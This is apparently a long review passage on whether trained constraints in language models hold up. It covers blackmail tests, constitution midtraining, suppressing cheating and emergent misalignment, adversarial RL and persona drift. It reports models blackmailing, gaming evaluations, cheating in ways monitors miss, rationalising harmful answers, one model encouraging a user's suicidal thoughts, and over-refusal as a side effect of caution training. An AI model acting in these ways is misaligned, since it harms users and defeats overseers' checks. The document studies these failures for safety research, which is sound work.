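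But training on imitations of the test didn't reduce misbehaviour on a broader automated assessment that the researchers had held out. A model can learn to recognise one kind of trap without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Such training also spoils the test, because a low score is no longer good evidence about other situations. Anthropic had used these scenarios in training the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, yet it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which never had this training. (The two models differ in other ways too.)

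The most efficient training set consisted of "difficult advice" conversations, in which the user rather than the AI faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. For example, a security architect at a power company asks whether automated defences should be allowed to disrupt more of the grid without human approval. The model explains why it matters that an earlier automated response caused a blackout, suggests faster ways to get approval, and leaves the decision to the people responsible. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice raised the test score as much as 85 million tokens of imitation scenarios. The resulting model also did best on the broader assessment.

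Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. Their evidence fits this, but they didn't test the effect of reasons separately. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to match the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than before training. But the rewriting may have changed the answers' tone, detail and judgement as well as their reasons. The advice also had some connection to the test, because the researchers began by giving Claude a summary of the problem, which was a model willing to take extreme action to advance its interests.

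### Documents and stories

The researchers also tried teaching the constitution itself. They took a model that had not yet learned to act as an assistant and trained it on invented blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution, and on stories about AIs behaving well. Many of the stories described ordinary but difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. They then gave the model some general chat training.

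| Training set | Tokens | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation scenarios, right answers only | 30 million | Average of three | 22% | 15% |
| Imitation scenarios, answers with more ethical reasoning | about 29 million | Average of three | 22% | about 3% |
| Larger version of the same set | about 85 million | Average of three | 22% | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | Average of three | 22% | about 1% |
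| Constitution documents with some stories | over 300 million | Blackmail only | over 60% | 25% |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others, because those models started from the finished Sonnet 4, which already behaved better. Another mixture, with more emphasis on stories, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure what makes the stories work. They wrote many of the stories to show healthy habits of mind, such as setting boundaries and staying calm, but say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

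Training on documents taught models the constitution's contents better than training on questions and answers with the same information. Models that knew the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they had learned more than how to recite it. Even so, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

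To see whether the gains would last, the researchers prepared four versions of a smaller model. One had only general fine-tuning, and the other three had first been trained on the constitution documents. All four were then trained with RL that rewarded harmless behaviour. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage, and Kutasov and colleagues report that the documents and the RL reinforced each other. This is encouraging, but the RL rewarded behaviour that the documents already encouraged. In a related setting, *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that harmless follow-up fine-tuning could erase the good behaviour while leaving capabilities intact. When rewards conflict with the rules, giving reasons for the rules has made little difference, as the next section explains.

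### How documents can change the lesson of the same examples

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) turned training on documents into a general method and tested it on open models. The developer starts with a model that has finished its original training and writes a specification of how it should behave and why. Another model generates many documents that discuss the specification, and the developer trains the first model on these as ordinary text. The developer then fine-tunes it on conversations that show the desired behaviour.

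The documents are meant to determine how the model generalises when the conversations fit more than one explanation. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with two specifications that explained the same cheese preferences, one by a liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for American culture. They trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1 8B on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on identical statements such as "I prefer cream cheese over Brie". The copy trained on the affordability documents then preferred cheaper art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

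The persona formula from the previous section roughly suggests why this could happen. Thrift and patriotism predict the same choice of cheese, so the cheese examples don't change the odds that the documents set between them. The formula doesn't explain why copies given the documents but not the cheese training showed the intended values less strongly.

Li and colleagues then used the method against the misbehaviour that Anthropic had found. Their specification explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were single chat exchanges, whereas the test again put the model in charge of a company's email. Misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning alone, on answers that included written reasoning, left it at 48% and 14% respectively. So the good behaviour carried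 over to a new format, although the specification dealt directly with the motives that the test provokes.

Explaining the rules helped, but so did more detailed rules and more fine-tuning. Li and colleagues compared three specifications built on the same five rules: the rules alone, the rules with reasons, and the rules with more detailed rules added to match the length of the version with reasons. Both additions reduced misbehaviour. The reasons did more to stop models from misusing a safety rule to justify harm, which Qwen2.5 did in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the reasons. With enough fine-tuning on written reasoning, Qwen3 did almost as well without the documents as with them.

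### Results from other groups

Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which wrote Claude's constitution, generated the training data, trained the models and ran the assessment. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for similar misbehaviour in models from several companies, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved well and reasoned fully about the situation in 99.5% of scenarios. This supports the claim that newer Claude models behave better on such tests, but it can't show which part of their training was responsible.

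Li and colleagues used open models and released several of them, so others could check the work. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, confirmed the large drop in misbehaviour in Qwen2.5-32B. When they replaced 2% of the fine-tuning examples with ones that contradicted the specification, misbehaviour rose from 6% to 31%, still below the 65% seen without the documents. The cheese experiment replicated less well. Across six models and two values, the documents clearly strengthened the effect of the cheese training in 6 of 12 cases and marginally in one more. In Llama they did so for patriotism but not for affordability.

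Baines and colleagues also invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading crews to ships, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by picking the cheapest crew. They trained a 110-billion-weight model on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the fair crew was also the cheapest. When the two later differed, the model chose the fair crew 90% of the time. The researchers then changed 164 of the fine-tuning examples so that the cheapest crew was right and the fair one wrong. A version fine-tuned on the altered set chose the fair crew 13% of the time. The persona formula predicts something like this, because a few examples that fit only one motive can outweigh a strong starting preference. In conversation, both versions recited and endorsed the charter about equally, so a developer who only asked about their values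 would have missed the change.

Rules that appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning carried over only partly. The researchers demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses in the fine-tuning and covered the other two only in the documents. The large model followed those two clauses 53% of the time, up from 19% without the documents, and a 27-billion-weight model followed them 37% of the time, up from 26%. Removing the worked examples of the two clauses from the documents shrank these gains. Most of these results come from single training runs in one artificial setting, and companies may have better methods than the public ones.

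OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a more negative result. A model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini was trained on some 340 million tokens of invented documents about AIs that make good choices, and then on mathematics and coding. The documents affected its answers to questions like those they were based on, but the effect faded in more realistic chat and disappeared when the model worked as an agent. Documents about AIs that misbehave usually led to similar scores. Blackmail was one of two exceptions, and there the good documents helped more. Blackmail may therefore respond unusually well to such documents, in which case the *Teaching Claude Why* figures may overstate their benefit elsewhere. But OpenAI's documents didn't explain a specification, and no training on good conduct followed them. Li and colleagues found that neither documents nor examples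 alone worked nearly as well as the two combined.

### Rewarding good behaviour

The effects of rewarding good behaviour directly seem to have spread further. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's usual RL data with conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. The new model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary RL on 44 of 53 tests that other people had designed or that OpenAI already used. The average gain was 9 points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and the model did significantly worse on three tests.

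In a stricter version, all the new conversations were about health, but the model still improved on tests unrelated to health. For example, on programming tasks that could be passed only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 14% to 40%. When the researchers kept the multi-subject conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement, so the benefit came from the reward rather than the subjects discussed.

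Some of the change came from the model becoming more cautious. It refused 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%, and about a quarter of the prompts in the alignment tests, up from 13%. It still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only the questions that both models had answered. The traits were also deliberately broad, so these results give little reason to expect that rewarding a model for saying "please" would affect its behaviour as widely.

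### A narrower trait: risk aversion

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained for a single preference that they could measure exactly. They hoped to make models avoid gambles with money and other resources, because an AI with bad goals might then accept a small, certain payment for cooperating instead of gambling on seizing power. The preference had to be moderate, since a model that always took the safe option would turn down obviously good bets. They defined the value of a gamble X as the certain sum the model should find equally attractive:

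CE(X) = −(1/α) · ln E[ e^(−αX) ]

A larger α means more caution, and they used 0.01 per dollar. A coin flip for $100 is then worth $38, so the model should prefer a certain $40. A 75% chance of $600 is worth about $138, so the model should prefer that gamble to a certain $5.

Their experiments, like those in Open Character Training, began with a short constitution containing statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". The model answered 960 open-ended prompts about subjects such as personal finance and computer failures. A copy of the model with the constitution in its system prompt then assigned a probability to each word in those answers, and training moved the model towards those probabilities. None of the prompts looked like the main test, a menu of gambles with numerical odds. For comparison, the researchers trained other versions directly on such menus.

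The two Gemma models learned the character almost as well as copies that were given it in their prompt, while the two Qwen models improved much less. In Gemma, the preference transferred strongly to choices about computing time, but only weakly to choices about saving lives or about a user's money.

The pattern was different when the researchers changed the form of the decision, for instance by hiding it in a longer task or replacing the odds with words such as "likely". The best character-trained Qwen models made the right choice in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46% to 57% for Qwen models trained on menus. For Gemma, training on menus worked at least as well. The larger Gemma model also became overcautious on every question designed to test whether it had learned the right degree of caution.

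All four models also developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards over later ones. This may naturally accompany caution, since a reward in hand is safer than a promised one, but a developer might not want it. Changes in power-seeking were small, and the preference for survival rose in some models and fell in others. General knowledge hardly changed. Dhoot and colleagues also found that statements about what the model is ("I am risk-averse") worked better than procedures for particular situations, which fits Anthropic's results.

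### Does teaching manners help to teach safety?

A commenter under *The Virtual Mother-in-Law*, a forum post complaining that Claude moralises, suggested that learning to enforce politeness might also help a developer enforce safety rules. If a developer can't stop its chatbot being rude because it can't make the chatbot follow any rule reliably, then rudeness and dangerous behaviour have a common cause.

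A developer who can't train a model to be polite has little reason to expect success with harder rules, because politeness is easy to describe, comes up in every conversation and is simple to check. Success with politeness is much weaker evidence that harder rules will work. Anthropic's chat training had been good enough for models that people mostly chatted with, but Claude 4 still resorted to blackmail when it had tools and a goal to protect. Even training on near-copies of the blackmail test didn't carry over to the broader assessment, and politeness is much less similar to that test than the copies were.

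Jagadeesh and colleagues found that OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, that did well on one test of good conduct did not reliably do well on others. The average correlation between tests was only 0.11, lower than we would expect if every rule depended on one general ability to control models. A single common factor accounted for 28% of the variation, compared with the 15% to 21% expected by chance. Some common cause probably exists, but it is too weak for politeness scores to stand in for safety scores. Training for one agreeable trait can even harm safety, as when training for cooperation made models more compliant with harmful requests.

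Whoever scores the answers can also always see whether they are polite, whereas some safety rules matter most when nobody is checking. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that rewards teach a model to follow a rule only where someone would notice a violation, and that example answers and explanatory documents give no more guidance on how to behave when nobody would notice. The claim about documents seems too strong, since a story can describe what an AI does when it is alone. But the paper's argument is a good reason not to expect a habit learned under constant scoring to hold without scoring.

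A developer's skill at training politeness could carry over to training safety. The developer could use politeness to compare examples, explanations and documents as training material cheaply, without having to provoke anything dangerous. The comparison would be informative only if the developer tested politeness in situations very different from those used in training, for example by training it in customer-service chats and then reading the emails that the model sends to strangers while working alone.

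## Does a constraint survive later training?

A model trained to be polite may go through several more rounds of training unrelated to politeness, and anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public. In recent experiments, training on unrelated material weakened a constraint a little or not at all. Training that rewarded the opposite behaviour overcame the constraint, although some of the model's other desirable behaviours survived.

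### The first few words of an answer

In 2023 Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on harmless data could unintentionally weaken its refusals. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) cites five later studies in which training on harmless tasks also damaged safeguards.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, offered an explanation. They call safety alignment shallow if training has mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. A shallowly aligned model is very likely to begin its answer to a harmful request with something like "I can't help with that", and the rest of the refusal follows. But if the answer begins any other way, the model continues much as its base model would. Qi and colleagues made an unaligned model look about as safe as an aligned one just by making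 refusals more likely in the first few tokens.

The divergence from the first section shows what "shallow" means. It is a sum with one term for each token:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ_t E[ log( π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π₀(y_t | x, y_<t) ) ]

Here y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is everything the model has written before it. In a shallowly aligned model, the first few terms make up most of the sum. RL with a divergence penalty may naturally produce this pattern, because if changing the opening is enough to earn the reward for refusing, changing later tokens only adds to the penalty.

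Some invented numbers show why this makes refusals fragile. The chance of a harmful answer is roughly

P(harmful answer) = P(compliant opening) × P(harmful continuation | compliant opening)

Suppose a model starts by agreeing to help in 2% of its answers to harmful requests, and 95% of those answers go on to be harmful. It gives harmful answers 1.9% of the time and looks safe in tests. A customer then fine-tunes it on cooking questions, where every answer starts helpfully, and the model now starts by agreeing to help with 30% of harmful requests. If 95% of those answers are still harmful, the overall rate rises to 28.5%, although the customer's data contained nothing harmful.

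*ShallowDefend* (2026) treats this account as still true of current models and reports a way to move the change made by training away from the opening of the output. The model assesses the conversation, commits to a decision, then replies. Training mostly changed the assessment and the tokens around the decision. But overwriting the decision still made the replies safer or less safe, so the model's safety still depended heavily on one part of its output.

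A politeness constraint may depend less on the first few words of an answer than a refusal does, because refusals have a standard opening while tone runs through the whole answer. This would not apply if the model had learned little more than to begin with a polite phrase.

### Do suppressed behaviours come back?

He, Jiang and colleagues (*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, 2026) gave models a known flaw, trained it away, and then trained the models further to see whether the flaw returned. They mainly used GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion weights, and the smaller Qwen3-4B.

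The first flaw was a narrow form of cheating, in which a model follows a hint to a wrong answer. The researchers trained each model to do this on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, most of which came with such a hint, for example a claim that an MIT researcher had chosen option E. They measured cheating as the share of questions that a model got right without the hint but got wrong, in the way the hint suggested, with it. In GPT-OSS-20B this share rose from 26% to 70%.

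The second flaw was emergent misalignment, produced by training GPT-OSS-20B on the insecure-code data described earlier. The model then gave misaligned answers to 29.5% of open-ended questions. This flaw has no single trigger, so a developer can't write training examples that target it directly.

He and colleagues compared several ways to suppress the flaws. For the cheating, SFT used 1,000 questions with misleading hints, each paired with sound reasoning and the right answer. Ordinary RL rewarded the right answer and penalised the one in the hint. Unlearning trained the model to make its earlier bad answers less likely. For emergent misalignment, they used 500 general safety examples written by Claude Opus 4.6. They also developed PEARL, which trains the model to recover when it is partway through a bad answer.

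Each method was judged on whether the flaw disappeared, whether it stayed away after more training, and whether the model kept its abilities. A method can remove the flaw but badly damage the model's abilities. After unlearning, Qwen3-4B followed fewer than 1% of the hints, but it also answered fewer than 1% of the hinted questions correctly.

The table gives the main results for cheating in GPT-OSS-20B. The original model answered 57.5% of the questions without hints correctly.

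| Method | Correct without a hint | Cheating after suppression | Cheating after 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | Cheating after 2,000 examples of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.2% | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Ordinary RL | 56.1% | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 58.7% | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

Unrelated training roughly doubled the cheating rate for both SFT and PEARL, a rise of about 0.7 on the log-odds scale from the first section. PEARL therefore kept its advantage because it started from a lower rate, not because it relapsed more slowly. The test had 200 questions, so a rate of 2.0% means only a few lapses in each run, although the researchers averaged three runs.

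Emergent misalignment didn't return after the same unrelated training. In the model suppressed with SFT, it fell from 3.6% to 0.9%. A drift back towards the original model could explain both results. The original GPT-OSS-20B followed hints 26% of the time but gave misaligned answers only about 1.5% of the time, so moving back towards it would bring more cheating and less misalignment. He and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it resembles the drift towards the base model that Hunter and colleagues found. If it's right, unrelated training mainly endangers constraints against things a model did before it was constrained.

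When the researchers trained the models on insecure code again, the methods differed much more. The table gives the rate of misaligned answers.

| Method | After suppression | After 2,000 insecure-code examples | After 18,000 insecure-code examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 3.4% | 9.3% | 16.2% |
| Ordinary RL after brief SFT | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
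| PEARL after brief SFT | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Original model, never made misaligned | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |

Here PEARL did slow the relapse. Misalignment rose by 0.5 on the log-odds scale, compared with 1.5 after SFT. The original model (last row) looked safer than the SFT model at the start, but became misaligned much faster when trained on insecure code. A low rate of bad behaviour before later training is therefore a poor predictor of the rate afterwards.

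GPT-4o-mini, a small model, both provided PEARL's reward and judged the results, so PEARL might only have taught the model to give answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly. He et al. checked this by having three other models grade the answers and by using other models to provide the reward. PEARL still performed best. It also kept misalignment to 2.0% on the 48 questions chosen before the original emergent-misalignment experiment, compared with 10.4% for SFT.

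### Practising recovery from bad answers

For PEARL, the researchers first collected bad answers from the flawed model. During training, they cut these answers at random points and had the model being trained continue from there. They scored only the continuation, so the model was rewarded if it changed course. Each training step also included answers that the model wrote from scratch.

Ordinary RL gives a model little practice at correcting a bad start, because once the model behaves well most of the time, nearly all the answers it writes during training are good from the first word. Later training on bad examples then makes bad starts common again, and the model has never learned what to do after them. Research on imitation learning found the same problem years earlier, when systems that learned only from expert demonstrations didn't learn how to recover from their own mistakes.

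Recovery reduces the second factor in the formula for harmful answers, which is the share of compliant openings that the model continues harmfully. Suppose this share is 20% in the invented example, instead of 95%. If fine-tuning on cooking questions again raises the rate of compliant openings to 30%, then 6% of answers are harmful rather than 28.5%.

Training on half-finished bad answers isn't enough by itself. He and colleagues also tried SFT on the same cut-off answers, each followed by a fixed correction sentence and a good answer. This lowered misalignment to 1.6% at first, but it rose to 12.5% after training on 18,000 insecure-code examples. In PEARL, the model instead tries several recoveries of its own and training favours those that work, which seems to have taught it something that copying a correction did not.

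PEARL also used up to three times as many sampled answers as ordinary RL, which could have explained some of its advantage. Tripling the number of answers for ordinary RL to match PEARL reduced misalignment after 18,000 insecure-code examples from 3.2% to 1.5%. PEARL's figure was still lower, at about 0.1%, so the cut-off answers helped beyond the extra sampling.

Plain SFT outlasted PEARL in one case, on Qwen3-4B. Both held cheating to about 7.5% after training on 500 new examples of cheating, but after 2,000 examples the SFT model cheated much less than the PEARL model. He and colleagues think SFT did well because its examples dealt directly with the misleading hints. Targeted examples may be enough when a developer knows exactly what triggers an unwanted behaviour, and PEARL's broader training is most useful when there is no clear trigger.

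PEARL also needs a judge that can recognise the bad behaviour. A wrong answer to a multiple-choice question is easy to recognise, but subtle flattery is harder. The bad answers all came from one flawed model, so the training may not cover the ways other models go wrong.

### When later training rewards breaking the rules

In the Anthropic experiments described in the previous section, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through RL, but that RL rewarded harmless behaviour. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) tests what happens when RL rewards harmful behaviour.

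Researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B character training based on a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses and be pro-American. The last two help measure the training's effect because the original model had neither preference. Training combined documents about the rules, example answers and RL in which a judge model scored how well each answer followed the constitution. The trained models adopted both preferences, gave fewer harmful answers and gamed simple written tasks less often, but they cheated on one set of coding tasks about as often as before.

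The researchers then used RL to reward models for breaking the rule against harm in some runs and the rule against gaming evaluations in others. Halfway through the harm runs, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of the test requests, compared with 82% for a model without character training. By the end, the two rates were about the same. When the researchers kept rewarding adherence to the constitution on other prompts, the rate of harmful answers still reached 65%.

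The rule against harm doesn't seem to have caused the delay. A model given the same character training without that rule showed a similar delay. Reminding the models of their constitution after the RL didn't restore their refusals.

The character-trained models did differ in how they reasoned before giving harmful answers. In 92% of these cases, their written reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for example because a makeshift knife was "just a small weapon". The model without character training did this in 34% of cases and often gave no justification. The character-trained models evidently retained their rules but had learned to interpret them too narrowly to prevent the rewarded behaviour. Khursheed and colleagues cite work by Colognese and Ward, who found similar rationalisation in models trained with an anti-cheating character that then learned to cheat.

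A developer could use this as a warning sign, since the arguments appear in the model's written reasoning. But the character-trained models still learned to cheat on coding tasks, and rewarding them for following the constitution in ordinary conversation at the same time didn't reduce the cheating. On one of the two coding tests, monitoring models also caught fewer of their cheats than of the other model's. They seemed to cheat more often on tasks where cheating was harder to spot.

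Some of the character training survived outside the rewarded behaviour. After learning to cheat at coding, the character-trained models still gamed simple written tasks about half as often as the other model. Training to give harmful answers made the other model lie more on the MASK honesty test, but barely changed how often the character-trained ones lied. The cheese preference mostly lasted, while the preference for America often faded, even when the later RL didn't reward breaking any rule. But after the RL that rewarded harmful answers, every model took harmful actions more often in a test similar to Anthropic's blackmail scenarios.

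The reasons given for the rules made little difference. One constitution stated only the rules, another gave as the reason for following them that they were in the model's constitution, and the third derived the other rules from loyalty to America. The three models became about equally harmful and rationalised in much the same way. This is evidence against relying on explanations to help rules withstand opposing rewards, but better explanations might still help. Loyalty to one country is an odd reason to be honest, and the explanations that worked at Anthropic were about the ethics of each decision.

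The researchers also used only one model, with one character-training run for each constitution. Their RL rewarded bad behaviour far more consistently than a developer would by accident, so ordinary products may not change as quickly. Still, the result shows that character training can fail to hold when rewards directly oppose it.

### Training broad traits

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested durability, using the OpenAI model they had rewarded for good traits. The 15 traits included truthfulness, fairness, openness to redirection and planning for what might go wrong. To produce the training conversations, they gave a language model a description of one trait and one of 12 subject areas, such as health, law or engineering, and it wrote a situation in which behaving well was difficult. In a conversation about planning, for instance, a user might ask how to install a risky software update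 on a company's equipment. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good answer, so the model wasn't rewarded simply for refusing or sounding cautious.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice. They did the same to a version saved before any RL. The table shows how far each model's scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Fall in the model without RL | Fall in the model rewarded for good traits |
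|---|---|---|
| Health questions (HealthBench) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Professional health questions | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with the Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give bad medical advice, but the damage spread much less in the model that had been through RL. On average, its scores fell by 0.07 less than the other model's on the health tests and by 0.26 less on the other tests. Khursheed and colleagues similarly found that models learned the rewarded behaviour but kept some of their character elsewhere.

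The baseline is a serious weakness. The comparison model had no RL, while the model trained on good traits had a large amount, only 5% of which concerned those traits. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that any long period of RL might have made the model's behaviour harder to change. The right comparison would have been a model given the same amount of ordinary RL, which they used in most of their other tests.

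They did use that comparison to test resistance to prompts. On five health and mental health tests, an instruction to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the average score from 0.40 to 0.14 for the model with ordinary RL, but only from 0.46 to 0.34 for the model rewarded for good traits. An instruction to act as a careful medical adviser raised both models' scores by about 0.09, so rewarding good traits hadn't simply taught the model to ignore instructions. This is better evidence that the reward for good traits itself made behaviour more stable, though against prompts rather than further training.

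### Good behaviour learned before post-training

A developer could also teach good behaviour much earlier in training. Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, and made about 1% of one model's training text invented documents about AIs behaving well. They tested the models on 4,174 dilemmas with two possible actions, such as whether an AI should design its successor to share its developers' goals or its own. On dilemmas related to the documents, the model trained without them chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained with them did so 9% of the time. On dilemmas from sources that the documents hadn't covered, the rates were 40% and 6%.

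The advantage lasted through post-training. After the same SFT and preference training, and with a prompt asking them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the two models had misalignment rates of 34% and 9%. Tice and colleagues then trained the models on another 1.86 million conversations of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. Misalignment generally stayed at its post-training level.

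This result seems to contradict Ji and colleagues' 2025 finding that models tend to return to tendencies from their original training. If that had happened here, the ordinary model should have moved back towards its earlier, higher rate of misalignment. But the test was mild, because the models had already seen the multiple-choice questions during their original training and the programming examples contained nothing that would train them to handle dilemmas differently. The dilemmas were also simple written choices, not tasks in which a model could act.

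Early training did not reliably protect the models against harmful fine-tuning. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned them on bad medical advice, reckless financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations, all of them became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. OpenAI got a different result with bad medical advice, possibly because rewarding a model's own good behaviour protects it better than training it on documents. But the two groups also used very different models, and OpenAI's weak baseline leaves the cause uncertain.

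### Why the content of later training matters

The RL formula from the first section helps explain these differences. For two possible answers to the same prompt, one that breaks a rule and one that follows it, the formula implies

log-odds of breaking the rule after = log-odds before + ( r_break − r_follow ) / β

Later training that is unrelated to the rule gives no extra reward for breaking it, so the last term is zero and the constraint should hold. In practice, such training still causes some change, because a model uses the same weights for many behaviours and altering them for one can disturb another. This is probably why cheating rose after training on unrelated reasoning.

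If later training rewards breaking the rule, a model with a strong constraint starts out breaking it less often, but the constraint can't stop the change indefinitely. Suppose one model breaks a rule 1% of the time and another 10%, and RL adds 7 to each model's log-odds of breaking it by the end of training. Halfway through, when RL has added 3.5, the models break the rule 25% and 79% of the time, and by the end they break it 92% and 99% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the pattern in the harmful-answer experiment, where character training made a clear difference halfway through and almost none at the end.

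Mild conflict lies between these cases. Most of the later training may be harmless while a small part contradicts the constraint. Experiments by Baines and colleagues showed that even a small contradictory part can have a large effect if the rest of the data doesn't counteract it.

Later training can also conflict with one behaviour but not others. Training a model on bad medical advice directly conflicts with giving good medical advice, but it conflicts with honesty about other subjects only if the model generalises beyond medicine. This may be why health scores fell so much in both OpenAI models, while the other scores held up in only one.

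The most likely threat to politeness is fine-tuning data that mildly conflicts with it. Few customers would deliberately reward rudeness, but many might fine-tune a model on curt technical answers or internal messages. The model could then become less polite because the examples happen to be blunt, much as the model in the first section learned to write in capitals. No experiment described here has tested this, so a developer would have to measure politeness after each kind of fine-tuning.

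### Drift within a long conversation

A constraint can also weaken during a conversation, without any change to the weights. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, who found that Llama-2-70B moved noticeably away from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this drift inside three open models, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They recorded each model's activations as it played up to 275 characters, from consultant to ghost. They then subtracted the average activations for the characters from the average for the model's ordinary assistant behaviour, just as a developer would calculate a politeness direction. The resulting "assistant axis" shows how closely a model keeps to its usual role at any moment.

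The researchers then used other models to play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three tested models stayed close to their usual role when helping with coding or writing, but moved much further from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened whichever model played the user.

The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the model's reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept the model in its role, while emotional disclosures and demands to describe its inner experience moved it away. These results don't quite fit the idea, implied by the word "drift", that the role wears away with each turn. A long conversation may be risky mainly because of the subjects it reaches. If so, a practical question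 could bring the model back. The history still matters, though, because the user's messages also depend on what came before.

The further a model was from the assistant end of the axis in one reply, the more likely it was to answer a harmful question in the next, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama gradually moved away from its usual role and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Leaving the role doesn't always lead to harm, though. A model moved about equally far from it when playing an angel or a demon, but gave more harmful answers as the demon.

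Lu and colleagues reduced this risk by setting a minimum position on the axis while the model writes. If h is the model's activations, v is the assistant axis (scaled to length one) and τ is the minimum, they replace h with

h − v · min( h · v − τ, 0 )

Suppose the minimum, τ, is 5. If the activations measure 2 along the axis, the formula adds 3. If they measure 7, it changes nothing. The method acts only when the model has moved too far, whereas ordinary steering acts all the time. The researchers set the minimum near the average for ordinary assistant answers and applied it in several layers.

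In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers to prompts that assign the model a harmful character by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Those prompts originally drew harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so after a 60% cut, roughly a quarter to a third of them would still work. The method requires access to the model's activations, which customers of a closed model don't have.

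Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model towards the assistant role but keeps it there only loosely. This matters particularly for warm chatbots, which invite people to confide in them and so will have many of the conversations in which models drift furthest from that role.

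## Do constraints keep their hold as models become more capable?

A constraint can protect people less as models gain new abilities, even if the constraint itself doesn't weaken. A newer model may refuse harmful requests in chat as often as its predecessor did, but also be able to run code, send emails and work alone for days. In recent tests, models often used tools to do things they refused to do in conversation. It is much less clear whether newer models behave worse in general, since successive models from the same developer have improved on some tests and got worse on others.

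The harm to expect from a model breaking a rule is roughly

H = n · p · s · d

Here n is the number of tasks, p is the chance that the model breaks the rule during a task, s is the chance that what it then tries to do succeeds, and d is the damage from each success. Tests of a constraint usually measure p, often only in conversation. Tools can raise p, and so can new abilities that allow actions the people who wrote the rule never considered. Growing ability can also raise n, s and d while p stays the same.

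### From chat to tools

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on the same harmful requests in several settings. The requests came from AgentHarm, a public test that supplies simulated tools for carrying them out. The table gives the percentage of requests each model refused.

| Model | Ordinary chat | Agent prompt, no tools | Tools available, told to reply in words | Told to use the tools |
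|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 94 | 96 | 55 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 89 | 97 | 72 | 61 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97 | 99 | 79 | 54 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97 | 97 | 81 | 30 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94 | 94 | 87 | 78 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95 | 92 | 86 | 67 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 73 | 81 | 64 | 45 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100 | 98 | 89 | 79 |

A prompt that encouraged the model to act as an agent had little effect on refusals by itself. Making the tools available lowered refusals in every model, even when the instructions asked for a text reply, and telling the model to use the tools lowered them further. The exact sizes of the drops are uncertain because a classifier model judged the chat answers, while the researchers checked the tool runs for calls to the relevant tools.

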